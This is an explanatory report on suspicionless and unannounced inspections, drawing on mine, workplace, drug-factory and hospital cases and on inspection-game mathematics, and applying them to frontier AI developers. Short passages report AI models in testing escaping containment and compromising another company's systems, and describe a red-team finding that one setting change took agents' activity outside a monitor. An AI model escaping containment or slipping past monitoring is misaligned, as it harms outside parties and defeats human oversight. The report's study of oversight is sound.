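# Suspicionless and Unannounced Inspections of High-Hazard Technologies

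## What suspicionless and unannounced inspections are

A suspicionless inspection is one that officials carry out without evidence that the site or person has broken a rule. An unannounced inspection is one whose timing the inspected party does not know in advance. Governments use both to check on mines, drug factories, restaurant kitchens and nuclear material, and often combine them, so the two can look like a single practice.

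A mine inspection in 2018 was both suspicionless and unannounced. At about four in the morning on 6 March, Terrance Norman, an inspector from the US Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), arrived at an iron ore processing plant in Silver Bay, Minnesota. He had come to continue a regular inspection, which Congress requires at every surface mine at least twice a year and every underground mine at least four times, whatever the mine's record. The safety representative who would normally have escorted him was off duty, so Norman went to a control room and asked the operator to find someone. The operator radioed the whole department that MSHA needed an escort. Norman finished his rounds and then cited the company for giving advance notice of the inspection, which mine safety law forbids.

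The company contested the $132 penalty and lost. In the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission's *Secretary of Labor v. Northshore Mining Company* (2019), Judge Jacqueline Bulluck held that an explicit warning of an inspection breaks the law even if the speaker only wanted an escort and nobody used the time to tidy up. She cited the Senate report behind the 1977 mine law, whose drafters worried about "the notorious ease" with which operators can hide hazards once they know an inspector is coming. The citation was for the warning alone and did not concern the condition of the plant.

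Visits like Norman's are routine. The Department of Labor's internal watchdog, the OIG, analysed 78,598 mandatory mine inspections that ended in fiscal years 2018 to 2021. It estimated that MSHA had failed to complete another 1,589, though MSHA reported a completion rate of nearly 100 percent.

### Suspicion and notice

Suspicion concerns why officials chose this site. Notice concerns what the site knows before they get there.

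The U.S. Supreme Court case *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) began when a workplace safety inspector visited an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho, without warning or suspicion of a violation. The owner, Bill Barlow, asked whether anyone had complained about his company. The inspector said no, and that the firm had simply turned up in the agency's selection process. The government later explained that it chose firms based on their industry's accident record and the number of workers exposed.

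In the Sixth Circuit's *KenAmerican Resources, Inc. v. United States Secretary of Labor* (2022), a federal appeals case from Kentucky, MSHA inspectors arrived at a coal mine the day after someone sent the agency an anonymous complaint about dangerous conditions there. As in the earlier visit, they came without warning and asked to be let in, but these inspectors had reason to think something was wrong at the mine. Theirs was a for-cause inspection, which is one triggered by a complaint, an incident or other specific evidence.

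Officials can also give notice, with or without suspicion. Some American cities used to post or mail a notice before they inspected all the housing in an area, as the U.S. Supreme Court mentioned in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967). A recent announced investigation took place at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, after some of its AI models broke into another company's computers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that two outside research groups then worked on site for six days, by arrangement with OpenAI. They were private researchers, not officials, but their visit resembled an announced official investigation because it followed specific evidence and everyone knew the dates.

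| | The site knows when | The site does not know when |
|---|---|---|
| **No evidence against this site** | Scheduled audit: a city posts a notice, then inspects every house in the district | Random surprise visit: an agency's selection process picks a firm, and an inspector appears at the counter |
| **Evidence against this site** | Announced investigation: experts agree dates with a company after an incident | Dawn raid: competition officials arrive without warning at a firm they suspect of price fixing |

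The rows in the table are less distinct than they look, partly because hazard is easy to mistake for suspicion. Under the U.S. Code's *Inspections, investigations, and recordkeeping* section, if a mine releases more than a million cubic feet of methane in 24 hours, MSHA must make at least one spot inspection every five working days, at irregular intervals. A perfectly run mine can release that much gas. The rule requires inspections where a mistake would be worst, whether or not inspectors suspect one.

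Inspections based on past behaviour are harder to classify. DiGiacomo-Rapp and Northey (2026), in *Mining watchdog restricts public access to inspection data*, describe MSHA's "targeted inspections", unannounced visits that concentrate on repeat violators. A bad record is evidence about the particular operator, but not of a current breach. These visits are closer to the for-cause row, and an operator with a clean record has an objection to routine inspection that a repeat violator lacks.

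### Degrees of notice

A site may know the date of an inspection months ahead, or it may know only the window in which inspectors could come. Charnock and colleagues use "unannounced" for reviews of the second kind, in which an AI company would know that evaluators could come within an agreed period but not exactly when. The Minnesota plant was in roughly that position. An MSHA inspection was already under way, and a supervisor testified that inspectors came on the night shift once in every inspection cycle, so the plant could expect a night visit but did not know which night it would be.

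Short-notice inspections give the site hours or days of warning. Arms control treaties sometimes provide for these as challenge inspections, which one state requests of another. Other inspections give no notice at all, but on a large site someone can still phone ahead to the work areas once the inspector arrives. At the Kentucky mine, the trip from the surface to the working areas took about thirty-five minutes. An inspector testified that in that time a miner could hang ventilation curtain, bolt some roof and clean up loose coal. MSHA plans for such warnings. In June 2024, the U.S. Department of Labor reported, a supervisor went ahead to one mine and secured its phone lines before the inspectors arrived.

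Permanent presence does not fit neatly on this scale, because there is no arrival to announce or conceal. An American slaughterhouse cannot kill animals for human food unless a federal inspector is there, and the US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors (officials based permanently at the site) at every nuclear power plant. Staff know that an inspector is in the building but may not know what he will look at next, and the site never has months between visits in which it can let its standards slip.

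### Searches, warrants and probable cause

American courts have argued about these inspections for decades, and later chapters of the argument depend on four legal terms.

An official conducts a search, roughly, when he looks into a place, or through papers or belongings, that someone can reasonably expect to keep private. An inspector who walks into the employees' work area at Barlow's over the owner's objection is conducting a search, but one who looks around from the customer counter is not, because any customer could do the same. A warrant is a judge's advance permission to search, and it specifies the place and what officials may look for there.

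A judge must find probable cause before granting a warrant. In a criminal case, probable cause means facts that give good reason to believe the evidence is in the particular place to be searched. In *Camara*, the U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of police looking for stolen goods, who may not search an entire city in the hope of finding them.

A routine inspection can't meet that standard, because nobody yet has any facts about the particular building. In *Camara* the Court allowed routine inspections but required what is now called an administrative warrant, a judge's permission for a regulatory inspection, which can rest on a neutral inspection plan instead of evidence of a violation. The plan can be based on how long ago inspectors last came, the type of building, or the condition of the whole area. *Barlow's* applied the idea to workplaces. The owner can see from the warrant that his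 building was chosen under a plan rather than on an inspector's whim, and how far the inspector may go. The inspection can still be unannounced, because a judge can issue the warrant without telling the firm.

Justice Stevens, writing for three dissenters in *Barlow's*, thought this was muddled. The Constitution forbids warrants without probable cause, so in his view it does not allow a warrant that requires no evidence of a violation. He would have dropped the warrant requirement and asked whether the inspection programme was reasonable. He had a point about the word "warrant", because a judge who signs an administrative one learns whether officials chose the site fairly but not whether anything is wrong there. Whether that is enough depends on what one thinks the warrant is meant to protect against.

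### High hazard

Barlow's business installed wiring and pipes, so suspicionless inspection is not confined to dangerous trades, but the case for it is strongest where the hazard is high. In this report, an activity is high-hazard to the extent that a failure could cause harm that is severe, irreversible, and borne by outsiders who had no say in the risk.

The severity of the possible harm makes it worthwhile to inspect many sites where nothing turns out to be wrong. Irreversibility weakens the usual alternative, which is to wait for the harm and then punish whoever caused it. Outsiders also can't easily protect themselves, because they can't see inside. The Court relied on this last point in *Camara*, observing that fires and epidemics can spread through a city, yet faulty wiring can't be seen from the street and even the occupant may not know about it.

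Few activities score equally on all three. An underground methane explosion is severe and irreversible but mostly kills mine workers, whereas a reactor or a large store of toxic gas also threatens people living nearby.

### Frontier AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI or Anthropic; statutes define the threshold by computing power, revenue or spending. An inspector might want to see the offices where staff decide what the models may do, the data centres where the models run, and records such as incident reports and logs of what the company's AI agents have done. The OpenAI incident shows how weaknesses in internal controls that outsiders cannot see can harm them. Models still in internal testing escaped the closed environment meant to hold them and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company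 that hosts AI models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates periodic or surprise inspections of data centres as deployable now, though labour-intensive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests limiting inspections to the largest clusters and examining only randomly chosen chips or racks, to protect trade secrets.

### Audits and tests

Much of the outside scrutiny these companies already receive is not inspection as the term is used here. Some of it is private audit, a review by a firm that the company selects and pays. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance, but the state sends no inspectors of its own.

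A government inspector enters under a power granted by the legislature, while a private auditor enters under a contract, which lets the company limit access. At OpenAI, the outside researchers could not query the model involved in the incident or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. Charnock and colleagues also warn that developers may commission one-off reviews when they expect good news, and that evaluators who hope for repeat business may soften their reports. A private audit can be unannounced, but only if the company has agreed to surprise visits in the contract.

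Private review can still be useful. In March 2026 one researcher from METR, an independent evaluation group, spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. The system covered only activity labelled as coming from one product, Claude Code, and METR found that changing a single setting relabelled an agent's activity so that it was not monitored at all.

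That finding also shows the difference between inspecting premises and testing a product or a person. Engineers can crash-test a car without visiting the factory, and a railway can test a driver for drugs without searching the depot. Most outside evaluations of AI have been product tests, in which evaluators send questions and tasks to a model over a remote connection and study its responses. Evaluators can learn a good deal about the model this way, but they could hardly have found the gap at Anthropic, because the fault was in the systems around the model.

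### The question

Anyone who defends visits like the one in Silver Bay must justify both choosing sites without suspicion and withholding notice. The first puts officials in the workplaces of people who may have done nothing wrong. The second means that those people cannot prepare, call a lawyer or put away secrets that are none of the inspector's business. A mine operator could consistently accept either one and object to the other. What must a government show before it may inspect people with a clean record without warning?

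## How random inspections deter and detect violations

When the feared event is rare, a company's clean record is some evidence of safety, but much weaker evidence than it seems. Companies with clean records will naturally cite them as a reason for inspectors to stay away.

### What a clean record shows

Take a hypothetical chemical plant that has run for twenty years without a major release of toxic gas. Assume that every year carries the same chance p of a release, and that one year's luck does not affect the next. The chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p)^n. How large could p be before the clean record became a surprise? Statisticians usually draw the line at 5 percent, which gives the equation

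(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05). The right-hand side is almost exactly −3, and when p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which gives the approximate 95 percent upper bound on an event's probability when the event has not happened in n independent trials.

For the plant, the upper bound is 3/20, or 15 percent a year (the exact figure is 14 percent). Twenty clean years therefore can't rule out a major release about every seven years. To lower the bound to one in 10,000 a year, the plant would need 30,000 clean years. An industry can pool its records, and a hundred plants with twenty clean years each would lower the bound to 0.15 percent a year per plant. But at that rate, one of the hundred would still have a release about every seven years. Pooling also assumes that the plants are alike,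 which an inspector would want to check.

Surgeons face the same problem. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch 1995) looked at published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations, none of which reported a blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series.

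A 95 percent bound is close to a worst case, though, and it is based only on the record. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, criticise the rule of three on these grounds. In one of their examples, 167 patients receive a new dye for X-ray images and none has a serious reaction, so the rule gives a bound of 1.8 percent. But doctors know that the old dye causes such reactions in 0.15 percent of patients. If they start by assuming that the new dye is probably about as safe, the bound drops to 0.11 percent, about a sixteenth of what the rule gives.

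The plant's managers could similarly argue that their valves are modern and their design is sound. They may well be right, but their argument depends on the condition of the valves, which an outsider must either take on trust or inspect. Corroded valves and disabled alarms are much more common than disasters, so an inspector may learn in a day what would take centuries to learn from accident records.

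### The deterrence condition

Inspectors can also change what a firm does before they arrive. A firm that weighs only money will comply when

inspection probability × detection probability × penalty ≥ gain from violating

where the detection probability is the chance that an inspection finds a violation that exists.

Suppose a plant can save $200,000 a year by skipping maintenance on its relief valves. Inspectors visit one plant in four each year, and on 80 percent of visits they would notice the neglect. The plant's chance of getting caught is 0.25 × 0.8, or 20 percent, so the penalty must be at least $1 million for the expected penalty to match the savings. If a plant that is caught must also give back the $200,000, a penalty of $800,000 is enough.

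Inspection rates are often far lower than one in four. The U.S. Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) covers about 8 million workplaces. According to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), OSHA and its state partners have the resources to visit less than 1 percent of them. At an annual rate of 1 percent, the penalty for the neglected valves would have to be $25 million. On this arithmetic, the $132 fine in Silver Bay could not deter a violation worth more than $132 at any inspection rate.

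It is tempting to conclude that a government can save money by hiring few inspectors and threatening enormous fines. Often it can't.

One reason inspections can fail to deter violations is that legislatures cap fines. If the maximum fine is $150,000, a plant that saves $200,000 a year by not fixing faulty valves still saves money even if inspectors catch it every year. More inspections won't change that unless inspectors can also order the plant to shut until it fixes the valves.

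A firm also can't pay more than it owns. If the plant is worth $20 million and neglected valves add a one in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that does $5 billion of damage, the expected damage is $500,000 a year, so spending $200,000 on maintenance would be worthwhile for society. But the plant's owners can lose only their $20 million, so their expected loss is $2,000 a year, and the threat of lawsuits after a disaster gives them almost no reason to do the maintenance. Inspections help because they allow the government to penalize the neglect itself, before anyone gets hurt. The plant couldn't pay the $25 million fine from the last example either, though, so the government would need to inspect more often, not just threaten a larger fine.

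Some violations are unintentional. A manager who doesn't know about a cracked pipe has not weighed the fine against the cost of repair. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes inspections aimed at deliberate rule-breaking from those for quality control and accident prevention, where there is no adversary. A penalty may still push the firm to search harder for its own mistakes. But inspections address unintentional violations mostly by finding them, so the probability of detection matters more than the fine.

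### Why the inspector should be unpredictable

A firm cares about the chance of an inspection while it is breaking the rules, but the deterrence condition uses a single number for the inspection probability. If the inspector always comes on a Monday, the chance is 100 percent on Mondays and zero for the rest of the week, so the firm can confine its violations to the other days.

Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, when they began working on how to verify compliance with arms control treaties. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys the field. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may gain by breaking a rule, and each chooses the best response to what the other is likely to do.

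*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) works through a simple case, ticket checks on public transport in Munich. If inspectors checked everyone, everyone would pay, and the checks would waste money. If inspectors then stopped checking, people would stop paying, and checks would be worthwhile again. No fixed choice is stable, so both sides end up randomising. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60 (invented figures), inspectors should check one passenger in twenty, because the expected fine (1/20 × €60) then equals the fare and a passenger gains nothing on average by dodging it. This is the same deterrence condition as before, assuming that a check always catches a passenger who hasn't paid.

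In this game, passengers dodge just often enough for the fines to cover the cost of the checks. If a check costs €1.50, that happens when 2.5 percent of passengers dodge. The inspectors would stop checking if passengers dodged less, and would check everybody if they dodged more. Munich's treasurer complained in 1997 that the fines brought in only about half of what the inspectors cost. Avenhaus suspects that the checks were not random enough in practice, partly because habitual dodgers recognised the inspectors and got away before they could be checked.

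Dresher (1962), in the RAND Corporation memorandum *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, studied inspections when the inspected party can count visits. The inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of days. The smallest version has two days and one inspection. The firm wants to violate once, and it sees whether the inspector came on the first day. The table gives the inspector's score, which is +1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one, and 0 if the firm complies.

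| | Firm violates on day 1 | Firm waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector comes on day 1** | +1: caught | −1: no inspection is left, so the firm violates safely on day 2 |
| **Inspector waits** | −1: missed | 0: the inspector comes on day 2 and the firm behaves |

Suppose the inspector comes on day 1 with probability p. If the firm violates on day 1, the inspector's average score is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. If the firm waits, the average is −p. The inspector should make these scores equal so that neither option is better for the firm, which gives p = 1/3. Von Stengel (2014) solves the general problem in *Recursive Inspection Games* and gets the same answer for this case. The inspector should usually save the visit, because the threat of inspection deters a violation on day 2 only if the visit hasn't been used.

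A single inspection offers limited protection, however. The firm's best reply is to violate on day 1 with probability one third, the same probability that the inspector visits that day, and to violate on day 2 if the inspector has already visited. The firm then gets away with a violation four times in nine and gets caught once in nine.

The inspector can deter more violations by committing to a random schedule. Suppose she announces the probability of a day 1 visit, draws the date using a method everyone trusts, and keeps the result secret. If that probability is slightly above one third, the firm prefers to wait. It then violates only if the visit comes on day 1, which happens about one time in three, compared with five attempts in nine without the commitment. Von Stengel proves that, for any number of days and inspections, the firm obeys the law while inspections remain if the inspector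 can commit to a random schedule. A regulator can therefore publish how often it inspects and still keep the dates secret.

Workers should also never be able to tell that their site has had its last inspection of a cycle. If workers at the Minnesota plant knew they would get only one night visit per cycle, they could relax at night once it was over. A regulator can avoid this by deciding at random in each period whether to inspect a site, regardless of whether it inspected the site in the last one, though it will then sometimes visit the same site twice in a row.

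Arms control officials have complained that these models treat a state as a likely cheat even though it has signed the treaty. Avenhaus replies that nobody can show that honesty is a state's best choice without working out what it would gain by cheating. That seems right, and it applies equally to firms. The assumption is a way of testing the inspection scheme and is not a judgment of the character of the people being inspected.

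### How many items to check

Once inside, an inspector can rarely examine everything, so she has to sample. Imagine N items, of which d are bad, whether they are valves, drums of waste or logs of an AI company's agents. The inspector picks n of them at random. The first pick misses the bad items with probability (N − d)/N. If it does, N − 1 items remain, of which N − d − 1 are good, so the second pick misses with probability (N − d − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. Multiplying these together and subtracting from 1 gives the chance of catching at least one bad item:

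1 − [(N − d)/N × (N − d − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − d − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)]

If 5 of 100 valves are bad, a random sample of 20 has a 68 percent chance of including at least one bad valve. To raise that chance to 95 percent, the inspector must check 45.

Larger sites do not need proportionally larger samples. If 5 percent of a site's 10,000 valves are bad, an inspector who checks 59 at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad valve. When the sample is a small part of the whole, the chance of detection depends on the number of items checked, not the fraction. The rule of three gives a quick estimate of the sample needed by dividing 3 by the share of bad items, and 3/0.05 is 60. If the inspector recognises a bad valve only 80 percent of the time, the effective share falls to 4 percent and she needs to check about 75.

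The formula gives a much lower chance of detection when only one item is bad. A random sample of 60 valves out of 10,000 then has a 0.6 percent chance of including the bad one. Random sampling is good at exposing widespread carelessness but poor at finding a single hidden object, even though one object can be enough to cause some catastrophes.

The calculation also assumes that the pool being sampled includes the bad items. Dresher warned that the inspected party may tamper with that pool. If a firm leaves its worst drums off the inventory, a sample drawn from the inventory can't include them, so inspectors should make their own list, or at least check the firm's list against something the firm doesn't control.

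### What the field experiments found

The effects of inspections are hard to measure because inspectors usually go where something has already gone wrong. Inspected workplaces have more injuries than others, which can make inspections look harmful. Injury rates also tend to fall after an unusually bad year even without an inspection, which can make inspections look useful. Random selection can fix both problems, but AISP's *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that standard statistical adjustments may not.

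California's workplace safety agency chose some firms in dangerous industries for random inspection between 1996 and 2006. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that the agency had not chosen. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) reported that inspections reduced annual injuries by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries by 26 percent, and that the decline lasted at least five years. The researchers counted workers' compensation claims instead of using the firms' own injury logs, because inspectors often tell firms to keep better logs, and better logs show more injuries.

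The study found no sign that inspections led to job losses or business closures. Some of the estimates were imprecise, and the one for sales was consistent with anything from an 8 percent fall to a rise of about the same size.

Levine compared the study to a clinical trial, which slightly overstates its rigor. Reviewers at the U.S. Department of Labor noted that the researchers did not have the list from which the inspecting agency drew its firms, so they had to build the comparison group by matching on industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip randomly selected firms. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate, although they accepted that injuries in both groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

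A bigger limitation is that Levine's study doesn't test the deterrence condition. As he told Congress, it did not measure how the threat of inspection affects firms that weren't visited. It does show that random visits make the visited firms safer, which is a good reason to make them.

A study of federal inspections produced a similar estimate. OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting programme focused on workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average, according to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*. OSHA assigned some of the inspections at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9 percent reduction.

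Another evaluation of the same programme was less favourable. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration Site-Specific Targeting* used a randomised trial and a comparison of workplaces on either side of the programme's cutoff. It was an attempt to measure deterrence directly, covering warning letters and the fear of inspection as well as inspections themselves. Neither method found a statistically significant effect overall, though this does not prove that the effect is zero. The evaluation looked at short-term effects, while Johnson and colleagues followed workplaces for five years, which may explain some of the difference.

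The result that most weakens the case for random inspection comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with the state's pollution regulator that doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of industrial plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. The plants' compliance improved only slightly.

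The extra inspectors found violations. In a 2014 working paper, Duflo and colleagues reported that plants in the experiment were more than twice as likely as others to receive a citation. But the regulator was no more likely to identify extreme polluters, those with emissions at least five times the legal limit, and regulation imposed serious costs mainly on those plants. This fits the deterrence condition rather well, because an ordinary violator's expected penalty was close to zero and stayed close to zero even when doubled.

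When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, half got fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expected to pollute most might get ten. Using a model fitted to data from the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

### Random or targeted selection

Johnson and colleagues also favour targeting. They used machine learning to predict where an inspection would prevent the most injuries, and estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting those workplaces. Choosing the sites with the highest predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

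Pure randomness, with every site facing the same odds of inspection, is a poor way to use a limited number of inspections, and game theory doesn't recommend it. Avenhaus notes that when some violations are more profitable than others, inspectors should put more effort where the profit is higher. The dates should be unpredictable, but the odds can differ from site to site.

There is still a good case for choosing some sites at random. If a regulator visits only the sites it considers risky, every other site has an inspection probability of zero, and no fine is large enough to satisfy the deterrence condition there. A firm may also be able to persuade the regulator that it is safe. An essay published by the Center for Progressive Reform argues that when OSHA targets by injury rate alone, it visits many fully compliant firms and misses firms that report their injuries inaccurately or whose hazards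 have not yet hurt anyone badly. Levine's testimony suggests how unreliable such reports can be. After OSHA imposed multi-million-dollar fines on a few large plants for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled.

Random inspections also produce the data regulators need to target other inspections well. A regulator that inspects only where it expects violations will never learn what it is missing elsewhere, and a computer model trained on its results would have the same blind spot. Johnson and colleagues could compare targeting rules because OSHA had assigned some inspections at random. Duflo and colleagues, although they favour discretion, found that the Gujarat regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted.

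A regulator that makes a tenth of its inspections at random seems to give up little for what it learns. Suppose it makes 100 of its 1,000 inspections a year at random. If a targeted inspection does twice as much good as a random one, the regulator loses 5 percent of the benefit it could have had. With Gujarat's ratio of three to one, it loses just under 7 percent. The real loss is probably smaller, because the regulator would drop its least promising targets first. If it draws the 100 from the sites it thought were safe and finds no serious violation, the rule of three implies that at most about 3 percent of those sites have one that its inspectors would have noticed.

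### From injuries to catastrophes

All these experiments measured harms that happen often, which is why researchers could detect a difference of 9 percent in injuries at 818 Californian firms. Catastrophes are too rare for researchers to measure the effect of inspections in the same way.

If each of the hypothetical chemical plants had a one in 1,000 chance of a major release every year, researchers who followed 409 of them for five years would expect about two releases. If inspections cut the risk in half, the researchers would expect one, and they could not distinguish that difference from chance. By a standard calculation, they would need around 47,000 plant-years in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. With 409 plants in each group, that would take 115 years.

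Injury rates are not a reliable proxy for the risk of a catastrophe, because the hazards that regularly hurt workers may have little to do with those that destroy a plant. An inspector can make a site safer by getting it to put guards on its machines and clear its walkways, yet miss that the emergency cooling system doesn't work. In California, injury costs fell much more than the number of injuries, which may mean that inspections were most effective at preventing severe injuries. But a severe injury to one worker is still very different from a disaster such as a toxic gas release that reaches a town.

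Researchers could instead measure the faults that come before a catastrophe, such as failed alarms and overdue repairs. These are common enough for an experiment like the one in California, and a regulator that already selects some sites at random could run it at little extra cost. The experiment would show whether inspections reduce the faults. Engineers would have to estimate how much each fault adds to the risk of disaster, and for a new technology they may not know.

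## What is gained by giving no notice

A chemical plant given a day's notice of an inspection could not replace the neglected relief valves in the earlier example, because that takes weeks. However, staff could switch a gas alarm back on just before the inspector arrived. She might recognise either violation on sight, but advance notice makes only the switched-off alarm harder to catch.

### Concealment time

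The concealment time of a violation is the time the site needs to hide or reverse it. A violation can escape when

concealment time < warning time

where the warning time runs from the moment anyone at the site learns of the inspection to the moment the inspector reaches the spot. It includes official notice, any leak, and the trip from the gate. In a coal mine the trip alone can give miners anywhere from 10 minutes to more than an hour, as the Portland Press Herald reported in 2010.

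The concealment times in this table are rough guesses, and "found" means only that the violation is still there to find.

| Violation | Concealment time | One hour's notice | One day's notice | One week's notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilation curtain down, or methane monitor switched off | 10–30 minutes | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes |
| Loose coal and dust in a working area | 4–12 hours | Found | Escapes | Escapes |
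| Missing cleaning and training records | 2–4 days to forge | Found | Found | Escapes |
| Birds nesting in a sterile drug plant | 2–4 weeks | Found | Found | Found |
| Staff who never learned their jobs | 1–2 months | Found | Found | Found |
| Building or ventilation system with the wrong design | 6 months or more | Found | Found | Found |

With even an hour's notice, an inspector would miss the kind of defect in the table's first row, which may be the most important kind in a coal mine. With a week's notice, the inspector would miss half of the defects listed. The rest would still be there, so an unannounced visit does almost nothing to help the inspector find them.

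Surprise matters for conduct that a site can easily reverse, and hardly at all for lasting defects. A mine that rehangs its ventilation curtain for an inspector can take it down again that afternoon. For lasting defects, notice can even do some good, since a plant that replaces its valves because an inspector is coming next month is safer afterwards and unlikely to put the old ones back.

An exception is a lasting defect that inspectors can see only through records. Eban (2019), in an excerpt from her book *Bottle of Lies*, describes an Indian drug plant whose flawless paperwork showed that its air, water and surfaces were free of microbes, even though the samples didn't exist. A plant like that might need only days to forge the results of a working laboratory that might take months to build.

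### Foreign drug factories

Drugs sold in the United States must meet the same standards wherever they are made, but for years the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected foreign factories differently from American ones. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2020 that the FDA almost always inspected domestic factories unannounced but gave foreign ones up to 12 weeks' notice. With that much notice, a factory has time to hide everything listed in the table except the building itself.

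In January 2014 the FDA cut the notice for inspections in India to one business day or less. The first plant it inspected under this policy belonged to Ranbaxy, which had pleaded guilty the year before to seven felonies over falsified drug data. The inspection was planned for a Monday, but an FDA official feared a leak, so he booked flights outside the agency's travel system and sent the investigators in on Sunday. According to Eban, they found dozens of workers backdating training, cleaning and laboratory forms, and a notebook listing the documents the workers still had to forge. The staff evidently expected to finish by Monday.

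Eban reports that the share of inspections ending in the FDA's most serious finding, "official action indicated", rose by almost 60 percent under the pilot. This is a before-and-after comparison, so some of the rise may have come from investigators looking harder after the Ranbaxy scandal or visiting worse plants. But finding a room full of people forging records is direct evidence of fraud, even without a control group.

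The FDA ended the pilot in the summer of 2015. Eban writes that the agency gave no explanation, and points to political pressure to approve more cheap drugs. According to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2022), the agency ended it because it had no adequate protocol or criteria for evaluating the pilot and wanted to analyse the data it already had. The FDA kept some of the pilot's practices. It stopped involving factories in its investigators' travel arrangements and began having colleagues brief investigators before an inspection.

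A second pilot, which began in March 2022, is better designed. The FDA plans to compare about 250 unannounced inspections in India and China with about 250 announced at least eight weeks ahead. By May 2024 it had started 142 of the 500, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024). The FDA counts an inspection as unannounced if the factory gets 72 hours' notice or less. Some factories get less than an hour, but 72 hours would have been enough time for the forgers at Ranbaxy, so the pilot may understate what inspectors would find if they gave no notice at all.

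Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA's inspections of foreign drug manufacturers remain challenged* reported that the FDA was still evaluating interim results from the pilot in January 2025. That May, long before the pilot was due to finish, the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections abroad. It argued that American firms faced surprise visits while foreign firms had weeks to prepare, and that its investigators still found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad. Equal treatment is a good argument for the change. The higher rate of deficiencies shows that investigators could find problems even when firms had notice, but not how much more they would have found without it.

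The share of surprise visits has since risen quickly. *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise*, an August 2026 article by two FDA officials, Miller and Zeta, reports that unannounced inspections rose from 47 percent of the India office's total in fiscal year 2025 to 87 percent in fiscal 2026 to date, and from 19 to 61 percent in the China office. In India, most of the change came from making fewer announced visits. The office made 139 inspections in the first period and 76 in the second, so it made about 65 surprise visits in the full year and 66 in the incomplete one. In China, the number of surprise visits grew from about 36 to about 70.

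Miller and Zeta give no figures on what these visits found. Rediff's *Indian pharma companies see sharp drop in adverse USFDA findings in 2025* (2026) counts 11 "official action indicated" findings from 212 inspections of Indian drug plants in 2025, down from 20 in 284 the year before. The rate fell from 7.0 to 5.2 percent, a drop small enough to be chance. An analyst quoted in the article thought the FDA had already weeded out the weaker plants.

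Even a large change in these figures would be hard to interpret, because surprise visits affect the number of findings in two opposite ways. They find more of the violations that exist, but a plant that expects them has a reason to commit fewer. To measure concealment alone, a regulator would have to surprise sites that expected a warning and compare them with similar sites that got one.

### What the hospital studies found

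*Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a Danish trial that randomly assigned 12 public hospitals to unannounced inspections and 11 to announced ones. Every hospital received a date for a meeting between its managers and the inspectors, and assumed that the inspection would take place in the two days before. The inspectors visited the announced group on those days and the unannounced group about three months earlier.

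The inspectors checked 113 indicators of organisation, patient care and safety, and made 16,202 usable measurements. The researchers had expected to find faults in about 5 percent of measurements at hospitals given notice and 10 percent at those given none. They found faults in 3.5 and 4.0 percent, and the adjusted difference of 0.6 percentage points was not statistically significant.

Ehlers and colleagues concluded that unannounced inspections were no better at detecting problems. Their trial rules out the difference they had expected, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.3 percentage points fewer faults in the unannounced group to 2.5 points more. But it could still have missed a sizeable effect, because only 3.5 percent of measurements at the announced hospitals showed faults, and an extra 2.5 points would be an increase of about 70 percent.

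The Danish trial also gave hospitals little reason to hide anything. The results stayed private and had no influence on accreditation, the official recognition that a hospital meets the standards. Many Danish doctors already thought accreditation wasted their time. If managers at the announced hospitals did nothing to prepare, the trial compared one unprepared group with another. Ehlers and colleagues mention rumours that managers deliberately did not prepare, but could not verify them. A drug factory that could lose access to the American market has much more reason to spend the weekend before an inspection working on its records.

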